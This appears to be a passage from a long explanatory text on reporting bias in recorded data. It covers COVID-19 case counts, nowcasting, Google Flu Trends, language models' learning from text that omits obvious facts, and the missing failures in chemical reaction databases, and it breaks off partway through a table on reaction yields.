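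The following weekend, the researchers offered tests to anyone who came in two minority communities in Indianapolis. Of the 898 people tested, 28.6% had a current or past infection, ten times the rate in the random sample. Some of that difference was real, since the random survey also found higher rates among Hispanic residents. But people worried about an infection also had more reason to come. Consistent with this self-selection, only 20% of those with a current infection had no symptoms, compared with 44% in the random sample.

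Surveys elsewhere in 2020 used much larger samples:

- In England, Ward, Atchison and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic*, posted home antibody tests to randomly selected adults. From 105,651 completed tests, they estimated that 6.0% of adults, or 3.36 million people, had antibodies by mid-July. About a third of those who tested positive had noticed no symptoms.
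- In France, *Prevalence of SARS-Cov-2 antibodies and living conditions* reports antibodies in 4.5% of 12,114 people drawn from the tax register, with up to 10% in the two worst-hit areas.
- Spain's national survey found 5.2%, according to *Prevalence and risk factors of SARS-CoV-2 antibody responses among healthcare workers*, and again a third had no symptoms.

A random sample can still give an inaccurate estimate if few of the people invited respond. Irons and Raftery left out a Connecticut survey that had found antibodies in 4.0% of people, because only 7.8% of those invited had responded. Using their own model, they estimated the figure at 8.9%.

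### How fast the reported share can change

A single survey gives c for one moment. To estimate how c changed over time, Irons and Raftery combined the random surveys from Indiana and Ohio with daily deaths, confirmed cases and test numbers. They estimate that Indiana had 14.7 infections for every confirmed case up to 1 May 2020, somewhat more than the survey alone suggested, and 2.3 over the whole period to 7 March 2021.

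The cumulative figure understates how much reporting improved because it includes the early months. Subtracting them leaves roughly 1.27 million infections and 650,000 confirmed cases, or about two infections per case, so c rose from about 7% to about 50%. If the same number of people had caught the virus in a week of April 2020 and a week of the following winter, the winter week would have shown about seven times as many cases.

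In England, a survey of randomly chosen people measured infections more directly. The survey, REACT-1, swabbed between 95,000 and 175,000 people in each of 19 rounds from May 2020 to March 2022. Eales, Haw and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months* to estimate that England's mass testing programme identified 36.1% of infections on average, though the share varied significantly over the period. The survey was expensive to run at this scale. According to *Twin peaks*, it took 14 million invitation letters to get 2.5 million valid results.

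### Nowcasting: estimating the reports still to come

Even the cases that an agency will eventually count don't all arrive at once, as with the late entries in conflict databases. Nowcasting estimates how many are still on their way. It starts by sorting cases by the day they occurred (usually the day symptoms began) and the day the agency received the report. Here is an invented outbreak as it looks on Thursday evening:

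| Symptoms began | Reported Mon | Reported Tue | Reported Wed | Reported Thu | Total so far | Share normally in by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Tuesday | | 48 | 36 | 24 | 108 | 90% | 120 |
| Wednesday | | | 56 | 42 | 98 | 70% | 140 |
| Thursday | | | | 60 | 60 | 40% | 150 |

The outbreak is still growing, even though the totals so far peak on Tuesday and then fall sharply. The agency knows from earlier weeks, whose reports are complete, that it normally receives 40% of cases on the day symptoms begin, 70% by the next day, 90% by the day after and the rest on the third day. Dividing each day's total by the share normally received by now gives the last column, where Thursday's 60 cases become 60/0.4 = 150.

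The most recent estimate is the least certain. If 150 people fell ill on Thursday and each had a 40% chance of a same-day report, the first count would typically differ from the expected 60 by about 6. Dividing the count by 0.4 to estimate total cases turns that difference into 15, so the 95% range is about 120 to 180, even if the agency knows the 40% exactly. When a smaller share of cases has been reported, the count is multiplied by a larger number, which magnifies chance variation more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies the method to a database of AI incidents and multiplies the latest month's count by up to five. With a multiplier of five, four fifths of the resulting figure is estimated rather than reported.

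A bigger danger is that the share of cases reported the same day changes. Suppose a laboratory adopts a faster system, so that 60% of Thursday's 150 cases arrive the same day. The agency sees 90 cases, divides by the old 40% and announces 225, which is 50% too many. If a public holiday cuts the same-day share to 20%, the agency sees 30 cases and announces 75. Nobody can tell from Thursday's count alone whether reporting sped up or cases rose. That takes a few more days of reports, and by then the nowcast is much less useful.

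### Nowcasts against final counts

Machine learning can help by letting the share depend on the patient, the place and the calendar. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025), in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, jointly fit one model that predicts how many cases occur on each day (λ) and another that predicts the probability that a case is reported after a delay of j days (pⱼ). The expected number of cases in the table cell for a given day and delay is λ × pⱼ. Their algorithm fills the empty cells with current estimates, refits both models to the completed table, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

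They first tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true counts. The last two days shared a calendar feature that had no effect on how many events occurred. All the models wrongly attributed part of the missing reports to that feature and predicted too few events on those days. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, recovered some of the shortfall, while a simpler linear model and a neural network did not. So even with the right structure, a model can mistake late reporting for a real decline if the latest days are unusual in some other way.

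To test the models on real data, they trained on 133,157 COVID-19 cases in Argentina with symptoms beginning before October 2021 and tested on 171,384 later ones. XGBoost again did best, and the neural network did worst. By their log-likelihood figures, XGBoost gave the actual delay about 27% more probability, on average, than the linear model.

All three models predicted too few reports in the first days and too many later because reporting had sped up. Anyone who used their predicted shares to scale up early counts would tend to overestimate the final number, as with the faster laboratory above. Wilsens and colleagues think reporting probably sped up because people had become more familiar with testing and the reporting process had become more efficient. The models' inputs included neither change.

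*Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (2025) tests another neural network, DPEPINN, on data that include case counts from Bogotá. DPEPINN's nowcasts were closer to the final figures than those of a standard neural network for sequences, especially for the most recent periods. It did best when it could use sensitive data without privacy protection. The paper calls the final figures "ground-truth". They are the right figures to check a nowcast against, but they include only reported cases.

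### Late reports and missing infections

Let I be the number of infections on a given day, c the share that the agency will ever record, and G the share of those records that have arrived so far. Then

reports so far = I × c × G

Nowcasting can estimate G, the distribution of reporting delays, because the delay of each late report can be measured once it arrives. An infection that nobody reports has no delay to measure and never appears in the table. As with any single record, the table would contain the same numbers if there were twice as many infections and half the share were reported.

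In the example, dividing Thursday's 60 cases by 0.4 gives the 150 that the agency will eventually record. If c were 36.1%, England's average, the number of infections would be 60/(0.4 × 0.361), or about 415. The agency can get the 0.4 from its own records, but it needs a survey to estimate c.

*Data-driven mechanistic framework with stratified immunity and effective transmissibility* shows how to use two antibody surveys to estimate c, the share of infections confirmed as cases. Suppose the share of people with antibodies in a region of one million rises from 5% to 8% between surveys. That is 30,000 new infections. If confirmed cases rose by 9,000 over the same period, c was 30%. If antibodies fade between surveys, the estimate of c is too high, because people who lose their antibodies offset some of the newly infected and make the rise look too small.

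*Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues that forecasting alone can't close the gap between reports and infections, and that models should represent the disease separately from how people observe it. Irons and Raftery had already used a version of this design. They could estimate c because they had random surveys from two states, but for the other states they had to assume that testing worked similarly.

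### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to avoid the delays of slow reporting. It estimated flu activity from Google searches, using data that arrived within a day. According to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013), Google compared 50 million common searches with official figures from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that tracked them best.

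Those official figures came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and gave the percentage of visits to participating doctors that were for flu-like illness. Many viruses cause such symptoms, and many people with flu never see a doctor. So Flu Trends was learning to predict the percentage the CDC would report one or two weeks later, rather than the number of people infected with flu.

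Olson and colleagues added up how far each source rose above its normal seasonal level in each epidemic, week by week:

| | CDC | Flu Trends at the time | Flu Trends as a share of CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, first wave of swine flu | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009, second wave | 59.2 | 43.8 | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 | 27.3 | 73.2 | 2.68 |

The original model missed the first wave of the pandemic almost completely. Google rebuilt it in September 2009 using data that included that wave, and the new version reproduced the spring outbreak well, with a ratio of 0.94. Because the new version was built with data from that outbreak, this result is weak evidence of how well it would track another unexpected one.

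For the week of 13 January 2013, Flu Trends estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC reported 4.52%. Even so, the weekly estimates that winter rose and fell with the CDC's figures almost as well as in earlier seasons (R² was 0.90). Estimates can correlate closely with reported figures and still be wrong by a factor of two, which matters to a hospital deciding how many beds it needs.

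### Did news coverage cause the overshoot?

In *Google Disease Trends*, Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues suggest that Flu Trends went wrong because heavy press coverage of a bad flu season worried healthy people, who then searched for flu. Flu Trends already had a filter for sudden spikes, since searches driven by news usually died down in three to seven days. That winter, some flu searches stayed high for the whole season, so the filter didn't catch them.

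News can drive searches. When the New York Times printed one of the model's search terms in 2008, Google saw traffic for that term rise immediately. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* found a peak in flu searches around the time COVID-19 entered the news, with no matching peak in the CDC's figures for flu-like illness.

News coverage may not explain most of the 2012–13 error. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) calls the evidence for the news explanation "tenuous". Google's main evidence is a chart of news volume against the model's errors. The chart is supposed to start in 2004, but the news line seems to begin only around 2010, so it leaves out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic. Coverage was probably at least as heavy in those periods, and the 2009 version of the model did relatively well.

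The errors had started earlier. Flu Trends' estimate was about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, but few people noticed because there wasn't much flu that year. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Lazer and colleagues think that changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible, because they can alter what people search for. That explanation fits the long run of errors better, but they haven't shown how much of the overshoot it accounts for either.

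Copeland and colleagues' own figures suggest that part of the problem was statistical. The model added its search terms together and gave the total a single weight, so a surge in a few terms could move the whole estimate. Retraining it on data up to 2012 would have cut the January estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%. Elastic Net, which weights each term separately, would have given 5.82%, removing almost four fifths of the error. The news explanation could still be right, since Elastic Net may have worked by giving less weight to the terms that news affected. Google also already knew the correct figure when it tried these alternatives.

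Google then adopted Elastic Net and added a correction for news coverage. The 2013–14 estimates were closer, but the estimated peak was still about 30% too high. Lazer and colleagues found that the new version was not significantly better than a model that used only the CDC's figure from two weeks earlier. Combining searches with past CDC figures and the season cut the average national error from 0.211 to 0.085 percentage points, so searches were useful mostly as a supplement to the slow official record. Google discontinued Flu Trends in August 2015, according to *Evaluating Google, Twitter, and Wikipedia as Tools for Influenza Surveillance*.

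### What forecasting projects score

Epidemiologists now compare their models in forecast hubs. Research teams submit forecasts in a common format every week, and the organizers score them when the official numbers come out. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which started in 2020, collected forecasts of reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The CDC's FluSight project scored forecasts of the same doctor-visit percentage that Flu Trends predicted, then later switched to hospital admissions of patients with confirmed flu.

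These projects apply proper scoring rules to the official number, so a team that correctly predicts a rise in infections will lose to one that correctly predicts a shortage of tests. The organizers also have to decide which version of the number to use. In the nowcasting example, the best forecast for Thursday is 60 if they use the first published figure and 150 if they use the final one.

Hospital admissions are a better target than cases in some ways. Seriously ill people go to hospital whether or not they can find a test at home, and admissions are what a hospital needs to know about. But their relation to infections isn't fixed. Applying Eales and colleagues' estimates for England to 100,000 infections gives:

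| | May to December 2020 | September 2021 to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hospital admissions | 2,600 | 760 |
| Deaths | 670 | 97 |
| Lag from positive swab to admission | 19 days | 7 days |

Vaccination and the milder Omicron variant made infections less severe, but severity did not fall steadily. Eales and colleagues estimate that the chance of an infection leading to death rose from a quarter of its original level in April 2021 to 43% by early summer, as the Delta variant spread. Age affects severity even more. In 2020, about 15% of infections in people aged 65 or over led to a hospital admission, compared with about 1% in younger people. An outbreak that moved from universities to care homes would therefore increase hospital admissions even if infections did not rise.

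So a model can forecast admissions perfectly and still be badly wrong about how many people have the virus. Someone who used the 2020 ratio of admissions to infections to work backwards from 760 admissions in early 2022 would estimate about 29,000 infections instead of 100,000.

The lag also changes how hard it is to forecast admissions. When 19 days separate a positive swab from an admission, most people who will enter hospital in two weeks' time already have the virus, so a model with good infection data can forecast mainly from existing infections. When the lag is seven days, many of those people haven't caught the virus yet. Equal scores on two-week forecasts from the two periods therefore don't indicate equal skill.

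Admission counts also depend on reporting rules. Between May and October 2024, US hospitals did not have to report COVID-19 and flu admissions to the federal government. If a hospital stopped reporting in May, the national count left out the patients it continued to admit. Training data from those months needs to show which hospitals were reporting, or a model will learn a false decline in admissions caused by missing reports.

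### Wastewater and virus genomes

Sewage offers a signal that doesn't depend on who gets tested. Many infected people shed the virus into wastewater, including those without symptoms, and laboratories can measure how much of it reaches a treatment plant. If the amount is W = kI, where I is the number of infections and k is the average amount that each contributes, and reported cases are C = cI, then

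C/W = c/k

Suppose reported cases stay at 500 a week while the wastewater signal doubles. If each infection still adds the same amount to the signal, infections have doubled and the share that gets reported has halved, perhaps because people have switched to home tests and don't report the results. Someone looking only at the case count would have concluded that the epidemic was stable.

C/W can change even when reporting doesn't, because k can change. A new variant may make people shed more virus, immunity may make them shed less, and heavy rain dilutes the sample, which matters if the laboratory doesn't correct for flow. Wastewater data alone also can't give the number of infections, because nobody knows k in advance.

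Estimates from virus genomes have the same limitation. Mutations accumulate as a virus spreads, so the variety among sampled genomes is evidence of how many people have it. *Rapid incidence estimation from SARS-CoV-2 genomes reveals decreased case detection in Europe* uses this to track changes in the share of infections detected in places such as Denmark, Scotland and Switzerland, and reports that European countries were detecting a smaller share in summer 2020. The method can show whether the share has doubled or halved, but not what it is.

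A random survey held at the same time would determine that value for either signal, and repeating the survey would show whether k had drifted. England could do this while REACT-1 was running, but the survey's last round ended on 31 March 2022, in a month when it was finding record levels of infection.

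## Ordinary facts that people seldom write down

Most facts about daily life go unrecorded because everybody already knows them, whereas many infections go uncounted because nobody tests for them. People rarely write that a man they met had two legs, or that they breathed all morning. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, large language models learn from this incomplete record by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text.

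### Murders, spleens and plane crashes

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The rarer event often had more mentions:

| More common in life | Mentions | Less common in life | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| breathed | 725,034 | murdered | 2,843,529 |
| was on time | 23,997 | was late | 368,922 |
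| motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 | plane crash or accident | 603,933 |
| lost the race | 10,430 | won the race | 66,011 |

The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. The web text contained roughly 7,300 mentions of plane crashes for each plane crash that year, and fewer than three mentions of motorcycle crashes for each motorcycle crash. The comparison is crude because the text also covers other years and countries. Phrases like "her eyes" were about 390 times as common as phrases like "her spleen", although nearly everyone has both.

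Gordon and Van Durme explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A pencil's colour is worth mentioning if it is blue but hardly ever if it is yellow. People also write about what interests them. They mention brown hair fairly often because they care what people look like, but red hair gets almost two thirds as many mentions despite being far rarer. A scratch on someone's arm is also unusual, but almost nobody writes about it. So the reporting probability c(x) depends on how surprising a fact is and how much people care about it.

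Early AI systems made odd mistakes as a result. Cyc, a long-running project to build a database of common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its database included only famous people from that period.

### What next-word prediction rewards

In pretraining, the label is the next word the writer wrote. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and training reduces its penalty under the log score. Because that score is strictly proper, the best prediction gives each word a probability equal to the share of writers who would use it in that context.

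Suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 30% of the green ones. For every 1,000 bananas, writers will describe 18 as yellow and 30 as green. If every description takes the form "the banana was yellow" or "the banana was green", the best-scoring model gives "green" a probability of 30/48, or 63%.

This prediction is correct about text and wrong only as an estimate of how many bananas are green. The best prediction also depends on the preceding words. Few people have reason to begin a sentence with "Most bananas are", but those who do usually continue with "yellow". A model that distinguishes these contexts can predict the biased text well and still answer a direct question correctly.

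### The colours of 521 objects

The first models researchers tested on such facts did badly. Paik and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how common each of 11 colours is for 521 everyday objects. They compared these ratings with the models' answers and with how often each colour word came just before the object's name in Google Books and Wikipedia. Here the ratings are the reference measurement, and the word counts are a coverage-only baseline.

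Picking the colour with the highest count in Google Books gave the right answer for 36.3% of objects. The language models scored 37.6% (RoBERTa), 36.1% (GPT-2) and 31.8% (ALBERT), even though Paik and colleagues tried ten phrasings and kept the best result for each object. The models did no better than the counts on the 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, whose colour people most often leave unstated.

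A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on models with up to 540 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as GPT-2. They used a single phrasing, "It is known that most carrots have the color", and put up to five worked examples before it. With five examples, the results were:

| | Correct, all objects | Correct, objects with one typical colour | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with text counts |
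|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | 36.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 43.8% | 53.0% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 58.2% | 73.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion | 63.1% | 82.3% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The three PaLM models make the cleanest comparison, because models in one family usually share their training data. The larger models' answers were much closer to the human ratings, but their correlation with the text counts hardly changed with size. The larger models had apparently learned something that isn't in the counts.

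How the question was asked also mattered a great deal. Without examples, the largest PaLM model got only 42.6% right. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of hundreds of other objects, so much of that knowledge must already have been in the model, and the examples probably helped by showing what kind of answer the question called for.

Liu and colleagues point out that larger models may do better merely because they remember more of the longer passages that state an object's usual colour. If so, the facts were in the text, and two- and three-word counts exaggerated its bias by missing those passages.

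### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

A model can learn an object's usual colour as a single fact, but to judge which of two events is more likely, it needs some sense of how often each happens. Selective reporting distorts that sense. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested this judgement with pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order. Some pairs contrasted a possible event with an impossible one ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"), and others contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny"). A model was right if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability.

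Five models averaged 96% on the impossible events and 78% on the unlikely ones, where guessing gives 50%. People scored 100% and 95%. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, got only 84%.

Selective reporting could produce this gap. Suppose nannies tutor boys 1,000 times and boys tutor nannies 20 times, and writers mention 1% of the first and 40% of the second. The text then contains 10 reports of the ordinary event and 8 of the strange one, so a model trained on the reports will assign them almost equal probabilities. An impossible event never happens, so it generates no true reports, however high the reporting rate. Fiction adds some false reports, but it too seldom describes impossible events such as a laptop buying a teacher.

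Kauf and colleagues also suggest that models may learn a rule about language, such as that the subject of "bought" should be a person. A model could use this rule to exclude the laptop without knowing how often things happen, but the rule wouldn't help with the nanny. In support of this explanation, a classifier they trained to recognize impossible events from a model's internal activity did much worse on unlikely ones. They did not count how often the training text describes each event, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from selective reporting.

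Newer models have the same weakness when researchers judge them by sentence probabilities. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 models, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on harder pairs of sentences. One pair contrasted "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "brake", which is impossible. On pairs like this, no model did better than chance, and many did worse. In a separate series of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference.

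Reporting bias is an unlikely cause here, because people don't report brakes issuing parking tickets. The models seem to give "brake" a higher probability because the word often appears in text about cars. A sentence's probability therefore depends on both what can happen and which words tend to occur together, so it is a poor guide to what the model has learned about events.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, examined the models' internal activity instead. They gave a model pairs of sentences, one from each of two categories, such as probable and impossible, and recorded its activity at the final full stop as a list of numbers. Subtracting one list from the other and averaging the differences over many pairs gave a direction that separates the categories. They could then classify new sentences by how far each one lay along that direction.

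In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories they tested on new datasets. It also held up on misleading pairs from the same collection that Michaelov and colleagues had used. Lepori and colleagues then used three of these directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and did the same with sentence probability. Some of their examples, from a model with 9 billion parameters, are:

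| "Someone is about to..." | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The comparison somewhat favours the internal directions, because they give three numbers per sentence and the probability gives only one. Both methods also needed people's answers to other sentences to turn those numbers into percentages. Even so, the model's internal activity clearly distinguishes five hours awake from five years, so the model had learned the difference from text even though its sentence probabilities barely reflect it.

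### What captions leave out

Photographs may help with this problem, since a picture of a banana shows its colour whether or not anyone mentions it. Kauf and colleagues cite Paik's study as part of the evidence that training on images as well as text helps with visual facts. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human and model ratings of words and found that the ratings of models trained only on text matched people's least well on the senses and movement. The ratings of GPT-4, which was also trained on images, were closer to people's, even for touch. GPT-4 differed from earlier models in other ways too, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

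But models usually learn what a picture shows from its caption, and people leave things out of captions too. They write "a group of cats", for example, because few readers care that there are six. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, for four kinds of information. They checked samples by hand and estimated that 1.7% of captions count things in the image, 0.2% place the image before or after some event, 0.1% describe where one object is relative to another, and 0.1% mention something absent.

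They then tested models called CLIP, which learn from LAION to match images with captions. The models had to choose the right caption for each image:

| | Chance | CLIP models trained on English captions |
|---|---|---|
| Position (on, under, left of, right of) | 25% | 26–31% |
| Before or after an event | 50% | 52–59% |
| Absence ("not red") | 25% | 12–13% |
| Counting from 2 to 10 | 11% | 43–64% |

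The scores for absence are below chance because the models tend to ignore the word "not". They choose the caption "a car that is not red" for a picture of a red car. The models did best at counting, which was also the most common skill in the captions. This fits the idea that reporting bias is to blame, but the counting images originally came from LAION, so the models may have seen them in training.

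Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since 0.1% of two billion captions is two million examples. Kamath and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that the training task is too easy. CLIP learns by picking out an image's own caption from a batch of others, and the names of the objects are usually enough for that. It rarely has to choose between two captions that differ only in "left" and "right".

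Across 32 CLIP models, adding data and parameters did not improve answers about position or time. It helped slightly with absence and more with counting, but not nearly enough to match human accuracy. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall either, and counting accuracy fell from 43% to 23%.

The paper's title overstates its results. LLaVA-1.5, which can write answers as well as match captions, scored 38% on position with 7 billion parameters and 62% with 13 billion. Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 98%, as did OpenAI's o1. Absence remained difficult, with o1 scoring 65% and GPT-4o 22%. The developers of these stronger models have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether scale or better captions explain the higher scores. All the models tested here date from 2024 or earlier and are well behind current ones.

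### Asking people to mention the obvious

Kamath and colleagues also tested a more direct remedy. They had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of which came from existing datasets. The table gives the percentage of captions with each kind of information:

| Instructions | Counting | Position | Before or after | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 23 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
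| LLaVA-1.5 | 38 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| PixMo | 43 | 21 | 1 | 12 |
| Kamath and colleagues' own | 39 | 14 | 44 | 52 |

Only the last set asked for all four. The LLaVA and PixMo instructions asked for counts and positions, and mentions of those became more common, but mentions of time did not. Making people write longer captions mostly produced more of what they would have mentioned anyway.

Language models that write captions need careful instructions too, and their captions can be false. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training data, and some of its descriptions gave the wrong count or put an object on the wrong side.

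Kamath and colleagues tested whether richer data would improve a model by training LLaVA further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary examples raised the score to 50.7%, a difference of about 19 of the 507 test images. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions, so the full remedy remains untested. That would require a large collection of captions written under the new instructions.

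Learning what is typical can also cause errors. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) showed three models grey versions of objects and asked what colour the object in the image was. The models answered "gray" only 15% to 23% of the time. One likely reason is that they gave the object's usual colour instead of the one shown, although a general preference for certain answers could also be responsible.

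### How a model can learn what nobody states

People can imply facts they never state, because they take them for granted. In Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day. Gordon and Schubert had used textual patterns to build a database of how often people do ordinary things such as eating a sandwich or getting married. They had to choose the patterns themselves, whereas a language model can learn any regularity that helps it predict the next word.

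This may be how large models overcome some of the bias, though none of these experiments shows that a particular answer came from such sentences. Text also contains some fairly complete records. A model trained on national accident statistics has the figure of 83 plane crashes in its training data, along with the hundreds of thousands of mentions.

Indirect evidence works best for facts that are the same everywhere. Billions of people have two legs, so a remark about any of them helps, even though most people never mention theirs. Information about touch and movement seems harder to recover this way. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) describes models as still far behind people in these areas and tests extra training as a remedy.

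An unreported raid on a village is a much harder case. It happened once, and if nobody wrote about it, there may be no other sentence that assumes it happened. A model could infer from general knowledge of the war that such raids are common, but not that this one took place. The same is true of a failed experiment that nobody published.

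## Chemical reactions: learning from published successes

A chemist who mixes two compounds and gets no product usually records the result in a laboratory notebook without publishing it. Models that predict chemical reactions therefore learn mostly from attempts that worked. A training example lists the starting materials (substrates), catalyst, solvent, base and temperature, and often the yield, which is the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. Some models predict the yield, and others recommend conditions for a given pair of substrates.

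*When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* (Voinarovska, Kabeshov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the commercial database Reaxys has about 1.7 million reactions from sources other than patents, and that a free collection has about as many from US patents. For each reaction, y is 1 if it works and s is 1 if the database lists it as a success.

### Familiar conditions and missing failures

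*Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Boser, Spies and Glorius, 2026) distinguishes two biases in published reaction data. Chemists prefer reagents and conditions they already know, so they never try most of the possible combinations, and nobody knows how those reactions would turn out. Chemists also seldom publish reactions that fail or give little product, so the database lacks those results even though somebody knows them.

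*What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* (Fitzner, Wuitschik and colleagues, 2020) shows how strong the first bias is. Fitzner and colleagues collected 62,000 of these reactions, which join a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom and are common in drug research. Two bases account for 79% of the reactions, and two solvents for 78%. They think this reflects cost, availability and history more than better results. Xantphos, the most popular ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst's metal atom and adjusts its reactivity), has a comparatively low average yield, perhaps because chemists use it when yield isn't a priority.

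The second bias appears in the yields. In high-throughput experimentation, robots run hundreds or thousands of tiny reactions and record every result, including the failures. Ismail, Landrum and Riniker (2026), in *Yield Smarter, Not Harder*, compared the yields from one such dataset with those reported in patents for the same type of reaction. The patent yields are mostly high, while many of the robots' reactions gave little or no product. Boser and colleagues show the same contrast for another reaction, using the Reaxys database instead of patents.

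The robots' results are not a reference measurement for the literature, though. They include more failures partly because robots try every combination on a grid, including ones no chemist would pick. Ismail and colleagues add that small errors in dispensing tiny volumes can also change the results, especially when conditions are marginal.

Notebooks come closer to showing how often chemists' own choices fail. *On the use of real-world datasets for reaction yield prediction* (Saebi, Nan and colleagues, 2023) describes 781 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions from notebooks at the drug company AstraZeneca, 39.9% of which yielded no product. In a 2025 dataset of 11,328 reactions that Neves and colleagues chose to be as varied as possible, fewer than 29% had a yield above 20%. The failure rate depends on which reactions somebody decides to run, so there is no single true rate to compare the literature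 with.

### Predicting the solvent for a Suzuki coupling

Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, tested whether a large, clean set of published reactions is enough to learn good reaction conditions. They took 16,748 Suzuki couplings from Reaxys. Each used palladium to join two ring-shaped fragments, at least one of which had an atom other than carbon in its ring. They left out patents and any reaction without a reported yield.

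Their models took the two substrates as input and predicted which of seven classes of base and six classes of solvent the chemists had used. The coverage-only baseline ignored the substrates and always gave the most popular answers, using only how often each choice appears in print.

For bases, the baseline was right 76.8% of the time, because most chemists use carbonates. The best network got 80.6%. Solvents are more varied, so Beker and colleagues used them to compare more advanced models:

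| Solvent prediction | First guess correct | Correct within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular solvents | 29.2% | 73.1% |
| Graph neural network | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Network with positive-unlabeled correction | 42.1% | 74.0% |
| Simple network | 45.8% | 75.9% |

Beker and colleagues conclude that none of the models did significantly better than the popularity baseline. That seems too strong for the first guesses, where the simple network beat the baseline by almost 17 points, and by 22 points in another run. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the networks, because rare solvents were given extra weight in training to keep the networks from just favouring popular ones. This probably lowered their scores on a test where popular answers are usually right.

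So the networks found some link between the substrates and the solvent. But the test only compares their predictions with the solvent the chemists used. A laboratory that specializes in one family of molecules may always use the same solvent, and a network could learn to predict that solvent from the molecules without learning whether it works well.

Work at AstraZeneca suggests that such habits are a large part of what these models learn. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained models on the company's notebooks, and the models' top three suggestions included the right set of reagents about 90% of the time. They also found that the models need regular retraining because chemists' choices change. The reactions work the same way from year to year, although new and better reagents appear.

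### Which conditions give the higher yield?

Beker and colleagues then tried to predict yields, because a model that could predict the yield under every set of conditions could recommend the best one. Their networks missed the reported yield by about 16 percentage points on average, about the same as the 16.3-point error from guessing the average yield, 77%, for every reaction. Yield-BERT, a more advanced model, reduced the error to about 14 points. Its error had been 8.1 points on a much narrower set of Suzuki couplings run by robots.

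Their networks' predictions also hardly changed with the conditions. For a pair of substrates, the predicted difference between the best and worst conditions was 5 to 10 points, whereas experiments show differences of 20 to 30.

The most informative test used 316 pairs of published reactions. The two reactions in each pair had the same substrates but different conditions, and their yields differed by more than 10 points. The models had to say which conditions had given the higher yield, so knowing which substrates react well was no help:

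| | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| More popular conditions | 43.7% |
| Reaction Conditions Recommender | 35.4% |
| Rel-GAT | 47.0% |
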